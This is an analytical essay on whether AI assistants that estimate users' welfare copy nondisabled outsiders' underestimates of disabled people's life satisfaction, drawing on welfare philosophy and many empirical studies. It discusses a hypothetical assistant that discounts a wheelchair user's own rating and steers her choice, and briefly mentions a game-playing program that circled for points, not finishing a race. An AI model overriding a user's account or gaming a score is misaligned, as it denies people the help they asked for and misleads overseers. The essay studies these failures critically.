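# Whether AI systems that judge users' welfare repeat outsiders' mistakes about disabled people's lives

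## What it means for an AI system to judge a user's welfare

An AI system judges a user's welfare when it estimates how well that person's life is going, or what would make it go better, and the estimate affects its answer. Conversational assistants do this, at least tacitly, when people ask them for advice about work, health or family. They learned about people's lives from text and ratings that other people produced. When the user is disabled, most of those people have never lived with the disability, and researchers have long known that people without a disability tend to misjudge what living with it is like.

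Suppose that a woman who has used a wheelchair for ten years writes to an assistant about a job offer. The new post interests her and pays more than her present one, but the hours are longer and it means a trip to another city every month. She mentions the wheelchair in passing. She says that she is happy with her life, about 8 out of 10, that she leans towards accepting, and she asks whether she should. The assistant can take her account as it stands and help her compare the two jobs. Or it can reason that a wheelchair user's days are probably exhausting already, discount the 8, and steer her towards the quieter post. Both answers might sound kind. The second rests on a guess about her life that she did not supply. (The same guess could also push the other way: an assistant that pictured her life as empty might urge the job on her as a rescue.)

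Nondisabled people, including doctors, tend to underestimate how satisfied disabled people say they are with their lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) reports that disabled people do rate their lives somewhat lower on average than the rest of the population, but not nearly as low as many nondisabled people assume. Here, an outsider is someone who judges a life with a disability without having lived it, and the gap is the difference between the life satisfaction outsiders predict and what disabled people report.

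An assistant could avoid judging users' welfare by doing only what they ask, but several recent proposals would encourage it to make such judgments. Developers commonly train assistants on raters' choices between competing answers, which rewards answers that please at the time. *Positive Alignment* (2026) points out that users may prefer flattery to truth, and *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) calls for training that takes long-term wellbeing into account. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want providers to offer at least one opt-in mode built for long-term wellbeing, in which the user picks the assistant's role and can overrule its advice. With the job offer, their "concierge" would draft the acceptance letter, their "collaborator" would think the choice through with her, and their "coach" would press her about the travel. OpenAI said in a post explaining its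 Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, that it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue.

All of this requires some view of what benefits the user. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) proposes a standard of "user welfare safety", meaning how safe a piece of advice is for the individual who acts on it, given that person's circumstances and vulnerabilities. The wheelchair is one of the woman's circumstances, but outsiders and disabled people tend to disagree about whether it is also a vulnerability and, if so, how serious it is.

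### Life satisfaction, mood and health

Life satisfaction is a person's own rating of their life as a whole, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, classes such ratings as "life evaluation" in its guidelines for national statistics offices. It distinguishes them from affect, a person's feelings at a particular time, and from eudaimonia, the sense that one's life is worthwhile and meaningful. Life satisfaction is by far the most common of these measures in official use. By 2023, close to 90% of OECD countries collected it in nationally representative household surveys.

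Affect changes faster than life satisfaction, and the OECD recommends asking about it over a short period, such as the past 24 hours. If the lift at the station broke down this morning, the woman may be furious at noon and still rate her life an 8. The tone of one message is therefore weak evidence of her life satisfaction, although it may be all an assistant has.

Health-related quality of life is even further from welfare. A widely used questionnaire, the EQ-5D, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, each on three or five levels of severity. *Multimodal Rehabilitation in Spinal Cord Lesion* notes that the form also includes a scale on which people rate their overall health, where 0 is the worst health they can imagine. Researchers often convert the five answers into a single index, where 1 stands for perfect health and 0 for death. The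 weights usually come from members of the general public, who imagine each state of health and judge how bad it would be, so the index already includes outsiders' judgements.

*Burden of disease in patients with Morquio A syndrome*, a survey of people with a rare inherited disorder that mainly affects the skeleton, reported an index value of 0.846 for adults who did not use a wheelchair, 0.582 for those who used one only when needed, and 0.057 for those who always used one. Anyone who took the last figure as a measure of welfare would conclude that these lives were barely better than death. Much of the drop may reflect more severe disease, but some of it comes from the form, on which a person who cannot walk has little choice but to report very poor mobility, whatever else is in their life.

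*Physical function and activity, pain, and health status in adults with myelomeningocele* reports mobility and overall health separately for 59 people with this severe form of spina bifida, who completed the EQ-5D questionnaire. Of the 22 who did not walk, 21 marked the worst level for mobility, yet overall health ratings did not differ significantly between walkers and non-walkers. Nine of the 22 non-walkers reported no pain or discomfort, compared with one of the 12 people in the group that walked best. The groups are small, so a real difference could easily go unnoticed, and the overall scale covers only health, not life as a whole. But if inability to walk had dominated how these people saw their own health, a difference in the overall ratings should have been visible even in groups this small.

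Wheelchair users have also complained about the wording. The young people in *Defining health-related quality of life for young wheelchair users* agreed that mobility can affect quality of life but objected to defining it only as walking. A 17-year-old said that the answer options seemed to leave gaps where he fitted. Michel, Engel and colleagues (2016), in *When I saw walking I just kind of took it as wheeling*, studied the same problem among people with spinal cord injury, some of whom evidently read "walking" as "wheeling" before they answer. The woman with the job offer could answer the EQ-5D honestly and get a poor index score, yet still rate her life an 8. An assistant that has learned to treat the index score as a stand-in for her own rating will start from too low an estimate.

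Explanations of that difference depend partly on how disability is defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* applies the word to conditions as different as blindness, multiple sclerosis and depression, and describes two main models. The medical model attributes disabled people's disadvantages to the state of their bodies or minds. The social model attributes them to a society that excludes people with impairments through its buildings and habits as well as open discrimination. The World Health Organization's classification treats disability as an interaction between a person's health and their surroundings. An assistant working from the medical model would follow up by asking the woman about her stamina, while one working from the social model would ask whether the new office and the hotels have step-free access.

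### Six things an assistant could follow

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, distinguishes six things with which a designer might try to align an AI system, and much of this debate still uses his list (*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, 2020). We can illustrate them by adding to the case that the assistant has access to the woman's old messages, which show that she has twice turned down jobs that involved travel.

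| Target | What the assistant goes by | What it does about the job offer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Her words, taken literally | Answers yes or no; if she tells it to write an acceptance, it writes one |
| Intentions | What she means by her words | Infers that she wants help in deciding, and compares pay, hours and travel |
| Revealed preferences | What her choices suggest she wants | Finds the two refusals and advises against the job |
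| Informed preferences | What she would want if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well | Finds out what the trips would involve, and recommends what she would choose in the light of that |
| Interests | What is good for her, whether or not she wants it | Weighs her health, income, friendships and independence, and recommends the job that serves them better |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, by her standards or society's | Applies a principle, for instance that adults choose their own work and an adviser must not hide serious risks |

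An AI system takes account of the woman's stated preferences mainly by following her instructions or her intentions. Gabriel thinks literal obedience is a poor goal. He cites a program that researchers trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, which went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Following intentions avoids such results, but people can form intentions on bad information. The woman may wrongly believe that the employer will pay for a companion on her trips.

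Revealed preferences are based on what someone did, which makes them look more solid, but many different sets of wants can fit the same behaviour, a problem called degeneracy. The woman may dislike travel, an airline may once have broken her chair, or the two jobs may simply have paid badly. The assistant cannot tell which from her refusals alone, so it has to assume a reason, and if it thinks of wheelchair users as worn out, it will choose fatigue. Gabriel adds that people who have had few opportunities may come to want less than they could have had. Philosophers call such a want an adaptive preference. That concern, if accepted, can apply to her 8 out of 10 as well as to her choices about jobs.

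To follow informed preferences, a designer has to pass the preferences people show through what Gabriel calls "a corrective lens or filter", and somebody has to decide which facts the user is missing. Adding train times or hotel layouts is harmless, but the supposed fact that full-time work with travel wears wheelchair users out may be only an outsider's guess. The filter also doesn't rule out harmful choices, because a well-informed person who reasons well may still want something that damages them.

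An assistant that aims to serve a user's interests has to estimate her welfare from the start, and any error in that estimate will affect its advice. Gabriel still sees much in favor of this approach, partly because an assistant that cared for people's interests would not help them harm themselves. He considers it incomplete because it does not say whose interests count or how to weigh one person's interests against another's. He prefers principles, which can combine some direction by the user with limits that protect her. This leaves open who chooses the principles. If nearly all of those people are outsiders, a rule such as "warn users about serious harm" will reflect their beliefs about which lives contain serious harm.

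### What would count as a mistake

Suppose the assistant privately rates the woman's life at 5, and she has told it 8. Whether it has made a mistake about her welfare, or only about her answer to a survey question, depends on what welfare is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Well-Being* groups the answers into three families. According to hedonism, a person's welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. According to desire theories, it is the fulfilment of the person's desires. According to objective list theories, certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good even for someone who neither enjoys nor wants them.

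A hedonist would ask how the woman's days feel and give her reports considerable weight, because she is well placed to know. A desire theorist would ask whether she has the work, company and freedom that she wants. Life satisfaction fits most easily with desire theories. The Happier Lives Institute argues that theories equating it with welfare are desire theories about one's life as a whole. On both views, a gap of three points is strong, though not conclusive, evidence that the assistant has misjudged her welfare.

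On an objective list theory, her 8 carries less weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on disability and wellbeing summarises the philosopher Daniel Brock's view that serious disabilities can cut people off from valuable activities even when those people are content. Stephen Campbell, Sven Nyholm and Jennifer Walter reply that prominent forms of impairment are in principle compatible with achievement, happiness, knowledge and rewarding relationships. The list itself can also be wrong. Martha Nussbaum's early lists of what a flourishing life requires included the use of the five senses, which would have meant that no blind or deaf person could flourish. From about 2000, she changed this requirement to being able to use the senses, in whatever combination a person has.

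Whether outsiders are mistaken about disabled people's lives depends partly on the facts and partly on what welfare is, so evidence of a gap between outsiders' predictions and disabled people's own reports cannot settle it alone. It is easier to test whether AI systems copy outsiders. A researcher can ask a model to predict disabled people's life satisfaction and check whether its answers are closer to outsiders' predictions or to disabled people's reports, without first deciding what welfare is.

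What an assistant should act on is a separate question from both. Someone can believe that there are objective facts about what is good for the woman, and that she is wrong about them, and still hold that nobody may interfere with her choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on wellbeing notes that these views are logically consistent. An assistant might also make the same error as outsiders but do her little harm because it only compared the two contracts. An assistant with an exact figure for wheelchair users' average life satisfaction could still advise her badly, since disabled people's lives vary widely and she has already said how her own life is going.

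## What outsiders predict and what disabled people report

To measure the gap, a researcher needs outsiders' predictions and disabled people's reports about the same condition, on the same scale. Some of the most cited studies have only the predictions or only the reports.

### Reports alone and predictions alone

Many people with serious and lasting disabilities call their quality of life good, although most outside observers think such lives undesirable. To find out why, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 disabled people for *The disability paradox*. Of the interviewees with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was excellent or good. Quality of life depended on much the same things for satisfied and dissatisfied people: a balance between body, mind and spirit, and good relations with their surroundings and the people in them.

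The 54.3% figure is a limited measure of the gap. Semi-structured interviews let people explain themselves at length, but they are a poor way to estimate a percentage for a whole population. Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed only disabled people. They took it as a premise that observers think these lives undesirable, and didn't ask any observers for an estimate. Nearly half of the people interviewed did not call their quality of life good, so an outsider who guessed "about half" would have come close.

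*Physicians' Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care* (Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues, 2021) reports physicians' views but not disabled people's ratings of their own lives. The researchers mailed a questionnaire to a random sample of US physicians in seven specialties, including family medicine, neurology and orthopaedic surgery, and 714 of the 1,225 eligible physicians completed it. One question asked how the overall quality of life of people with "significant disability" compares, in general, with that of people without disability, with five possible answers from a lot better to a lot worse. "A little worse" or "a lot worse" was the answer of 82.4% of the physicians. More than a third of the sample had a significant disability themselves or a family member who did, and they were no more optimistic than the rest (84.0% chose one of the two "worse" answers, against 81.7%).

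The 82.4% may include doctors who were right, because the question concerns an average and their answers are mistaken only if the actual average differs. Suppose that disabled people in some country rate their lives at 6.8 out of 10 on average and everyone else at 7.3. A physician who ticked "a little worse" would be right, and one who ticked "a lot worse" would probably be wrong, but the 82.4% includes both. Nobody asked the physicians for a figure that could be checked against disabled people's own ratings.

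Disabled people do report lower average life satisfaction in some places. In Liberia, *Inter- and intra-household perceived relative inequality among disabled and non-disabled people* compared disabled people with nondisabled people of the same age and sex from other households. After adjustment for education and wealth, the disabled group's life satisfaction was about one point lower on the survey's scale. *Life Satisfaction Among Individuals with Physical Disabilities in Saudi Arabia* reports an average of 19 out of a possible 35, which it classes as low. It had no nondisabled group, but it compares its results with a separate study of 453 adolescents without disabilities, only 21.7% of whom were satisfied with their lives. About 45% of the disabled Saudis were at least slightly satisfied. The ages differ too much for this comparison to prove anything, but it is a reason to be cautious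 about blaming disability for the low average. An outsider who saw only that average might easily attribute all of it to disability.

Some writers claim more than these data support. Stahl (2025), in *Disability, Quality of Life, and Vitalism in End-of-Life Care*, holds that disabled people, even those with seriously limiting conditions, rate their quality of life about as highly as nondisabled people do. If that were true everywhere, most of the physicians in the survey would be mistaken. But Stahl's evidence includes Albrecht and Devlieger, whose sample contained only disabled people and so cannot show how their satisfaction compares with anyone else's. The Liberian figures are evidence against Stahl's claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a safer claim, that disabled people's ratings are somewhat lower on average but much higher than many outsiders expect. Testing the second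 half of that claim requires asking outsiders what they expect.

### Both sides on one scale

In *Quality of life following spinal cord injury*, Gerhart, Koziol-McLain and colleagues (1994) surveyed emergency nurses, technicians and doctors at three major trauma centres. The 153 who completed the questionnaire were asked to imagine that they had a severe spinal cord injury. The researchers compared their answers with ratings that 128 people with high-level injuries had given in earlier research. Only 17% of the staff expected an average or better quality of life, while 86% of the injured group reported one. Only 18% of the staff imagined that they would be glad to be alive, compared with 92% of the injured group who said they were.

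These differences are very large, though weaknesses in the design could have inflated them. The 128 injured people had survived long enough to be surveyed, and they answered at another time and for another study. The staff were also forecasting their own lives, which is a slightly different task from predicting what patients would say. But these weaknesses are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Even if, for every injured person surveyed, the data had missed another whose quality of life was below average, the 86% would fall to 43%, which is still two and a half times what the staff expected.

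The same staff make decisions about people in the first hours after an injury. Of those surveyed, 41% thought that resuscitation after severe spinal cord injury was too aggressive, and 28% thought that a patient's future quality of life should help determine treatment. If they had such an injury themselves, 22% would want nothing done to keep them alive, and another 23% would want only pain relief. Only 22% would want every intervention necessary for their survival, according to Gerhart and Corbet's later discussion of the survey.

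People answering a single questionnaire may be having a good day, or may claim to be happier than they are. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) tried to avoid both problems by recording mood as it happened. They recruited 49 people with kidney failure, who needed a machine to filter their blood three times a week for about three hours each time, and 49 healthy people of similar age, education, sex and race. Everyone carried a handheld computer for a week. It beeped at random moments, usually once in every 90 minutes of the day, and the person rated their mood just before the beep by tapping one of five buttons, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Patients answered 39 times on average. At the end of the week, both groups read a description of life on dialysis and estimated what their mood would be if they lived it.

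| Average mood, from −2 to 2 | Dialysis patients | Healthy controls |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Own typical week, as estimated beforehand | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Life on dialysis, imagined from the description | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Life without ever having had kidney disease, imagined | 1.16 | (not asked) |

The difference between 0.70 and 0.83 could easily be due to chance, and with this many people the researchers would probably have detected a true difference of 0.23. Healthy people predicted that they would feel bad on average if they were on dialysis, but the patients recorded fairly good moods, more than a point higher on a scale that spans four points. The patients made a similar error in the other direction. They thought they would have been much happier if they had never been ill, and their estimate was well above what healthy people recorded.

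At some of the beeps, participants also rated their life as a whole on a scale from −3 to 3. Patients averaged 1.1 and controls 1.3, again with no significant difference. But the controls had forecast only mood, so the study can compare forecasts with reports for mood but not for life satisfaction. Both groups also averaged 2.1 for tiredness on a scale from 0 to 6. An assistant that assumed these patients were worn out, as the one in the job-offer case assumed about a wheelchair user, would have been wrong about the average patient.

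Riis and colleagues also checked, as few others have, whether patients who refused to take part differed in mood from those who agreed. Only 35% of eligible patients had agreed, so the researchers asked most of the refusers a single question about their usual mood, and 79% of those asked answered. Their average was 0.74, close to the participants' 0.70, which makes it less likely that only cheerful patients signed up. The comparison doesn't show whether patients and healthy people mean the same thing by "very pleasant". Ruling out this kind of scale recalibration needs separate evidence.

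People with locked-in syndrome, one of the most severe physical disabilities, are fully conscious but cannot speak or move most of their body. In the classic form, they communicate by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. For *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association. They asked each member to rate their present life on a scale from −5, the worst period they had ever had, to +5, the best period of their life before the syndrome. Of the 65 whose answers were complete enough to use, 47 rated their lives at 0 or above, with a median of +3, and the researchers classed them as happy. The other 18 had a median of −4. Most were therefore doing well by their own standards, but a sizeable minority were close to the worst they had known, so an average score would describe neither group.

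The much-quoted 72% who were happy are 47 of 65 respondents, and the selection of those respondents is a serious problem. Seventy-seven members never replied, and another 26 sent back incomplete forms and had less education and more pain than the 65 who were included. If all 103 missing people had been unhappy, the share of happy members would be 28%. That is surely too low, but Bruno and colleagues think that most of the likely biases push the result upwards, including people having to answer through a helper. Their scale does guard against respondents meaning "good, for someone who is locked in", because its top is the person's own best time before the illness.

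This study did not include outsiders either. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023), a scoping review, notes that earlier studies found patients' quality of life to be better than carers and relatives assume. In the study without outsiders, only half of the patients who called themselves happy wanted resuscitation if their heart stopped, and four of the 59 who answered a question on euthanasia wished for it. An adviser evidently cannot infer from a person's rating of their present life what they want done in an emergency.

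### Putting a value on a state of health

Much of the remaining evidence comes from health economics, where researchers have asked patients and the public the same questions for decades. They aim to give each state of health a number, called its "value" or "utility", so that a health service can compare treatments for different conditions. The number uses the same scale as the EQ-5D index, where 0 is death and 1 is full health.

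A common method is the time trade-off, which *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers* describes step by step. An interviewer asks someone to imagine living for 10 years with a condition, such as being unable to walk, and then dying, and offers a shorter life in full health instead. The person might prefer 9 healthy years but refuse 5. The interviewer varies the number of healthy years until the person cannot choose between the two lives. If that happens at 7 years, the person would give up 3 years out of 10 to be rid of the condition, so its value is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. Someone who would not give up any time values it at 1.

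Economists then multiply the value by time, so ten years at 0.7 count as 7 "quality-adjusted life years", the unit many health services use to measure benefit. A low value makes a cure look more worthwhile, because a cure would gain 3 such years. It also makes keeping the person alive, still unable to walk, look less worthwhile than keeping a healthy person alive, because ten more years would count as 7 instead of 10.

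A member of the public who does this exercise is predicting what their own life would be like with a condition they have never had. A patient who does it about their present health is giving a kind of report, but it doesn't measure life satisfaction. A man who rates his life at 9 might still give up a year to walk again, and a miserable woman might give up nothing because her children are young. In *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn’s disease*, 30% of patients refused to trade any time to avoid severe Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut, compared with 10% of the public. The people who refused may have been content with their lives, or just unwilling to die sooner.

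Riis and colleagues cite a 1978 study in which Sackett and Torrance found that dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56, whereas healthy people estimated it at 0.39. But in *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences*, Dolders, Zeegers and colleagues (2006) pooled 78 estimates from 33 articles covering many conditions and found practically no difference between the two groups' ratings. This was true whether patients were valuing their own health or a described state.

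In the thesis *Mind the gap*, Peeters (2011) reached a different answer with a meta-analysis of 30 studies and 40 comparisons, first published with Stiggelbout in 2010. Patients gave higher values than other people by a fifth of a standard deviation, which statisticians usually call a small effect. In the time trade-off, the difference was 0.05, or half a year out of ten. There was no difference in the standard gamble, in which people choose between living with a condition for certain and a gamble that brings either full health or death. Peeters suggests that newer studies explain part of the disagreement with Dolders and colleagues, and that the earlier team may have introduced errors by counting several results from the same people.

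Peeters' average combines two very different results. When patients and the public both did the time trade-off for a state described on a card, their answers differed by 0.02. When patients valued their own health, the difference was 0.24, or 2.4 years out of ten. An assistant with a disabled user is in the second situation, because it has to estimate the value of a life the user is already living. The 0.24 rests on only three comparisons, so I am less confident of it, and Peeters declines to draw practical conclusions from it. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* also concludes from several studies that the difference tends to be much larger when people value their own state.

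Another reason not to treat the small averages as a refutation of Gerhart and colleagues is that Peeters left out studies in which outsiders guessed patients' answers. In the remaining studies, outsiders mostly said how they would value a condition if they had it themselves. Someone might give up five of ten years of life to avoid blindness and still predict, correctly, that most blind people are satisfied with their lives. The reverse is also possible. The valuation studies therefore show that patients and the public often value a described condition similarly, but not how well the public can predict what patients say about their lives.

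Recent studies found small differences in both directions. In *Differences in health state valuation for small, low-risk thyroid cancer* (2025), 70 members of the public and 72 thyroid cancer survivors used the time trade-off to value ten descriptions of the disease and its treatment. The public's values were lower for all ten, by 0.044 after adjustment for age, sex and income, or about five months in ten years. The article also cites a study that found the opposite. In that study, the public valued general states of health more highly than people with breast or colorectal cancer did, with a larger gap for worse states. An earlier review described in *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values for Dementia* had mixed results. Patients gave lower time trade-off values than the public, but higher values when they were rating their own health.

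Severity may explain some of the inconsistency in these findings. In the study of Crohn's disease, about 200 patients and 221 members of the public valued the mild form almost identically, at 0.87 and 0.88. For the severe form, patients gave a value of 0.73 and the public 0.65, and for severe disease with fistulas (abnormal channels from the bowel to the skin), 0.69 and 0.59. This fits the idea that outsiders are most wrong about the conditions that frighten them most, though the cancer study just mentioned found the reverse for severe states. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, suspect that measurement methods produce most of these differences.

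### Differences between disabilities

The largest gaps are for physical conditions that outsiders can easily picture, such as a broken neck or dependence on a machine. Applying those figures to disability in general would be rash. Iezzoni and colleagues had separate questionnaire sections on mobility, vision, hearing, intellectual disability and serious mental illness, but they asked about quality of life only for "significant disability" as a single category. The physicians may have had very different people in mind. Riis and colleagues excluded blind and deaf patients, so their result does not cover sensory disability.

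Outsiders may make the opposite mistake about mental illness and overestimate the welfare of people who have it. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* reports some evidence that people who have had mental health problems give lower values to such states than the general population does, because they attach more weight to mental than to physical impairments. The evidence concerns imagined states, not people's ratings of their own lives, and Peeters excluded mental health altogether. If the finding holds, a system that had learned outsiders' beliefs would underestimate the welfare of a user in a wheelchair and overestimate that of a user with depression. Raising every estimate for disabled people would then make the overestimate for depression worse.

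Patients with other illnesses show a different pattern. In *To What Extent Do Patient Preferences Differ From General Population Preferences?*, Ludwig, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues compared patients and the public in Germany and Spain. In both countries, patients gave more importance than the public did to mobility, self-care and usual activities, and less to pain, anxiety and depression. This counts against the view that outsiders simply exaggerate how much walking matters. People can care a great deal about getting around and still be satisfied with their lives, perhaps because they have found a way to do it without walking. The young wheelchair users made a similar point when they objected to a questionnaire that treated mobility as walking.

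Chronic pain is a harder case, because none of the large gaps comes from people who were mostly in pain. The dialysis patients averaged 1.4 for pain on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 1.1 for the healthy controls. Mavaddat, Sadler and colleagues (2021) interviewed 28 people some months after a stroke for *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* Eight had significant physical disability but called their health good or excellent. Seven had hardly any disability but called their health fair or poor, and they tended to talk about pain, exhaustion and worry about the future. The groups are tiny, and they rated their health, not their lives as a whole. But an outsider who judged these fifteen people by what they could physically do would have ranked the two groups in the opposite order from their own ratings. An assistant could make the same error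 if it treats a mention of a wheelchair as bad news but overlooks "my back has hurt for months."

Researchers studying the lives of people with intellectual disability often ask someone else about them. *Enhancing quality of life in individuals with neurodevelopmental disorders*, a 2026 editorial, introduces a set of recent studies. In one, five adults with intellectual disability said they felt they belonged at work. In another, researchers interviewed 165 family caregivers about independent living among adults with cerebral palsy. Caregivers know the person far better than a stranger, but they have not lived with the disability, and *Assessing the relative importance of key quality of life dimensions* cites evidence that their ratings diverge from the person's own. Comparing caregivers' accounts with strangers' guesses therefore measures how much two kinds of outsider differ.

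Some people are missing from nearly all of these samples. Riis and colleagues excluded patients with dementia. Mavaddat and colleagues excluded people with marked cognitive problems or severe aphasia, the loss of language that a stroke can cause. Their sample also included nobody who was significantly disabled and reported poor health, although such people surely exist. The studies that compare predictions with reports come mainly from North America and Europe, while the Liberian and Saudi surveys include no predictions.

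The surveys also mostly reached people who had been disabled for some time. Every dialysis patient had been on the machine for at least three months, and the people with locked-in syndrome had lived with it for a median of eight years. Someone who became disabled last week may be much less satisfied than any of them, and may well ask an assistant for advice. Bruno and colleagues found that people who had been locked in for longer were happier, and they offer two explanations. People may adapt, or unhappy people may die sooner, from complications, less vigorous treatment or decisions to end their lives. In the second case, a survey held years later would mostly reach people who were happier to begin with.

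## The case for acting on what the user says

Surveys can miss people who are too ill or too unhappy to answer, but the woman with the job offer has answered, and her answer is 8. On one view, the assistant should take her at her word. The main argument runs as follows:

1. A person living a life has evidence about it that outsiders lack.
2. Outsiders tend to guess too low when they estimate how satisfied people with physical disabilities are.
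3. An assistant that learned about disabled people's lives from outsiders will tend to guess too low as well.
4. If it puts its own estimate in place of the person's word, it will tend to underrate that person's life and give advice suited to a worse one.

The woman can draw on ten years of her own daily life, while the assistant has one message and whatever other people have written. Averaging her rating with the assistant's estimate would not help much. Suppose that people's own ratings are off by about a point, too high as often as too low, and that the assistant's estimates are always three points too low. The mixture with the smallest average squared error then gives the estimate only a tenth of the weight, which turns her 8 into 7.7. An even split would turn it into 6.5, and would do the same to every other wheelchair user who asked. Over many users, errors in people's own ratings partly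 cancel out, but the assistant's error always runs in the same direction, so all of these users would get advice that was too cautious.

The argument for acting on what the user says assumes that the assistant's estimates resemble outsiders' guesses, and that may be true of only some systems. The argument also applies to disabled people who are unhappy. Outsiders may overestimate the welfare of a user with depression, and an assistant that trusts the user's own report is less likely to dismiss "I'm at 3 today".

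### Nizzi's defence of patients' reports

Marie-Christine Nizzi, a cognitive scientist at Dartmouth College, applies this argument to medicine in the commentary *Should We Trust Patient-Reported Outcomes?* (2021). She thinks doctors should combine their technical expertise with what patients tell them about their own thoughts, feelings and sensations. She was responding to research on who should get new and costly care for disorders of consciousness, where a low estimate of a patient's quality of life can affect whether they get treatment. Dartmouth's *Speaking Up to Give Voice to the Severely Disabled* (2021) describes two objections that she rejects.

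One objection is that patients call their lives good only because they do not grasp how severe their condition is. That is hard to believe of the 30 respondents in Nizzi, Blandin and Demertzi's *Attitudes towards Personhood in the Locked-in Syndrome* (2018), who had been locked in for 13 years on average and described their daily care in detail. Some brain injuries do reduce a person's awareness of what they have lost, so the objection can be right about a particular patient, but it needs evidence other than the patient's high rating of their own life.

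The other objection is that patients answer strategically, because a good rating might earn them more resources. But they could just as easily have an incentive to give a low rating, since that makes a cure look more valuable. Strategy also doesn't explain the very low ratings that some people with locked-in syndrome gave Bruno and colleagues. The woman with the job offer has nothing to gain from the assistant by saying 8.

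The 2018 survey also shows what it is like to have someone else's judgement replace one's own. A person with locked-in syndrome asked others with the condition what they expected from home helpers. Twenty-three of the 30 described being treated as objects, and their examples included helpers "pretending they understood" and "making decisions for me". One question asked what felt unacceptable, so the answers show what people resent, not how often it happens. One respondent liked using an eye-controlled computer, calling it "a space of freedom where I can do what I want". A computer that second-guessed its user's words would have undermined that freedom.

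### Testimonial injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker would say that such helpers can wrong people as knowers. She calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than they deserve. *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry* retells her example of a white police officer who asks a Black driver whether the car is his and disbelieves his truthful answer because of racial prejudice. It can be fair to disbelieve someone, such as a known liar, but this driver has given the officer no reason to doubt him.

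Slack and Barclay (2023), in *First-person disavowals of digital phenotyping and epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, describe how others attribute disabled people's satisfaction with their lives to sour grapes or to an inability to imagine anything better. In an example Slack and Barclay take from David Peña-Guzmán and Joel Reynolds, a patient with a mobility impairment comes in with a rash and blames an allergy, but the clinician assumes that the wheelchair has been rubbing the skin.

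A simple way to test an assistant for the same fault is to send it the same message about the same job from someone who does not use a wheelchair. If it accepts the 8 from that person but discounts it from the woman, it is treating her as less credible because she uses a wheelchair. It is debatable whether a program can be prejudiced, but the people whose text and ratings it learned from certainly can be, and such an assistant disbelieves her either way.

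If a wheelchair user rates her life an 8, an AI assistant has little statistical reason to discount it to a 5. A large discount would make sense if wheelchair users were much less satisfied than other people, because a high rating from one of them would then more often be a fluke. But disabled people's own ratings are, on average, only somewhat lower than everyone else's, so adjusting her 8 towards that average would lower it only slightly more than it would lower anyone else's 8. To get to 5, the assistant would need a much lower average, which probably comes from outsiders' guesses.

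### Lives that outsiders cannot imagine

Even an outsider without prejudice may be unable to picture the woman's life. The philosopher L. A. Paul opens her book *Transformative Experience* with a chapter, *Becoming a Vampire*, about someone who has one chance to become a vampire and whose friends have all done it and love it. Paul argues that this person cannot work out what it would be like for them until they have done it. Their friends' enthusiasm is of limited help, because the friends now have the preferences of vampires.

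Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you could not have learned from descriptions and also changes what you care about. Tasting durian, a pungent fruit, for the first time teaches you what it tastes like but doesn't change the rest of your life. Becoming a vampire would do both, and she thinks having a first child does too. Another of her examples is a man, deaf from birth and at home in the Deaf community, who is considering an implant that would let him hear.

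An outsider who imagines using a wheelchair tends to imagine losing the ability to walk, and judges the loss by the preferences of someone who walks. The woman has had ten years for her habits and priorities to change. If Paul is right, the outsider lacks knowledge that effort and good will cannot supply. A language model has lived neither life and has only testimony to rely on, and wheelchair users' testimony should count for more on what their lives are like.

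Many philosophers think Paul exaggerates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports Elizabeth Harman's view that caring for a much younger sibling gives you some evidence of what parenthood is like. Amy Kind thinks a skilled imagination can build up from familiar experiences to unfamiliar ones. Nomy Arpaly blames poor imagination, made worse by people's confidence in it, and gives the example of a family that does not believe a depressed relative. These replies weaken the claim that outsiders cannot know what an unfamiliar experience is like, but Arpaly's gives outsiders another reason to listen. The encyclopedia notes that the replies are least convincing about gaining or losing a sense.

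Paul's argument limits the user's authority too. The man considering the implant knows what deafness is like for him but not what hearing would be like. The woman knows better than anyone what her present life is like, but not necessarily what a job with monthly travel would be like, since she has never tried one.

An average for other wheelchair users applies to the woman only if she is not an exception, and her own rating of 8 is some of the best available evidence of whether she is. Sarah Moss, another philosopher whom the encyclopedia discusses, gives a similar example. Suppose that half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline pain relief do. Someone who may decline it cannot simply apply the figure of one half to herself.

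### Disability as a difference

Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher who has been disabled all her life, defends a "mere-difference" view of physical disability in her book *The Minority Body*. On this view, physical disability is neutral in itself and can be good, bad or indifferent for a person, depending on what else is in their life. On the opposing view, which Barnes calls "bad-difference", disability would still tend to make people worse off in a society with no prejudice against disabled people and every accommodation they could need.

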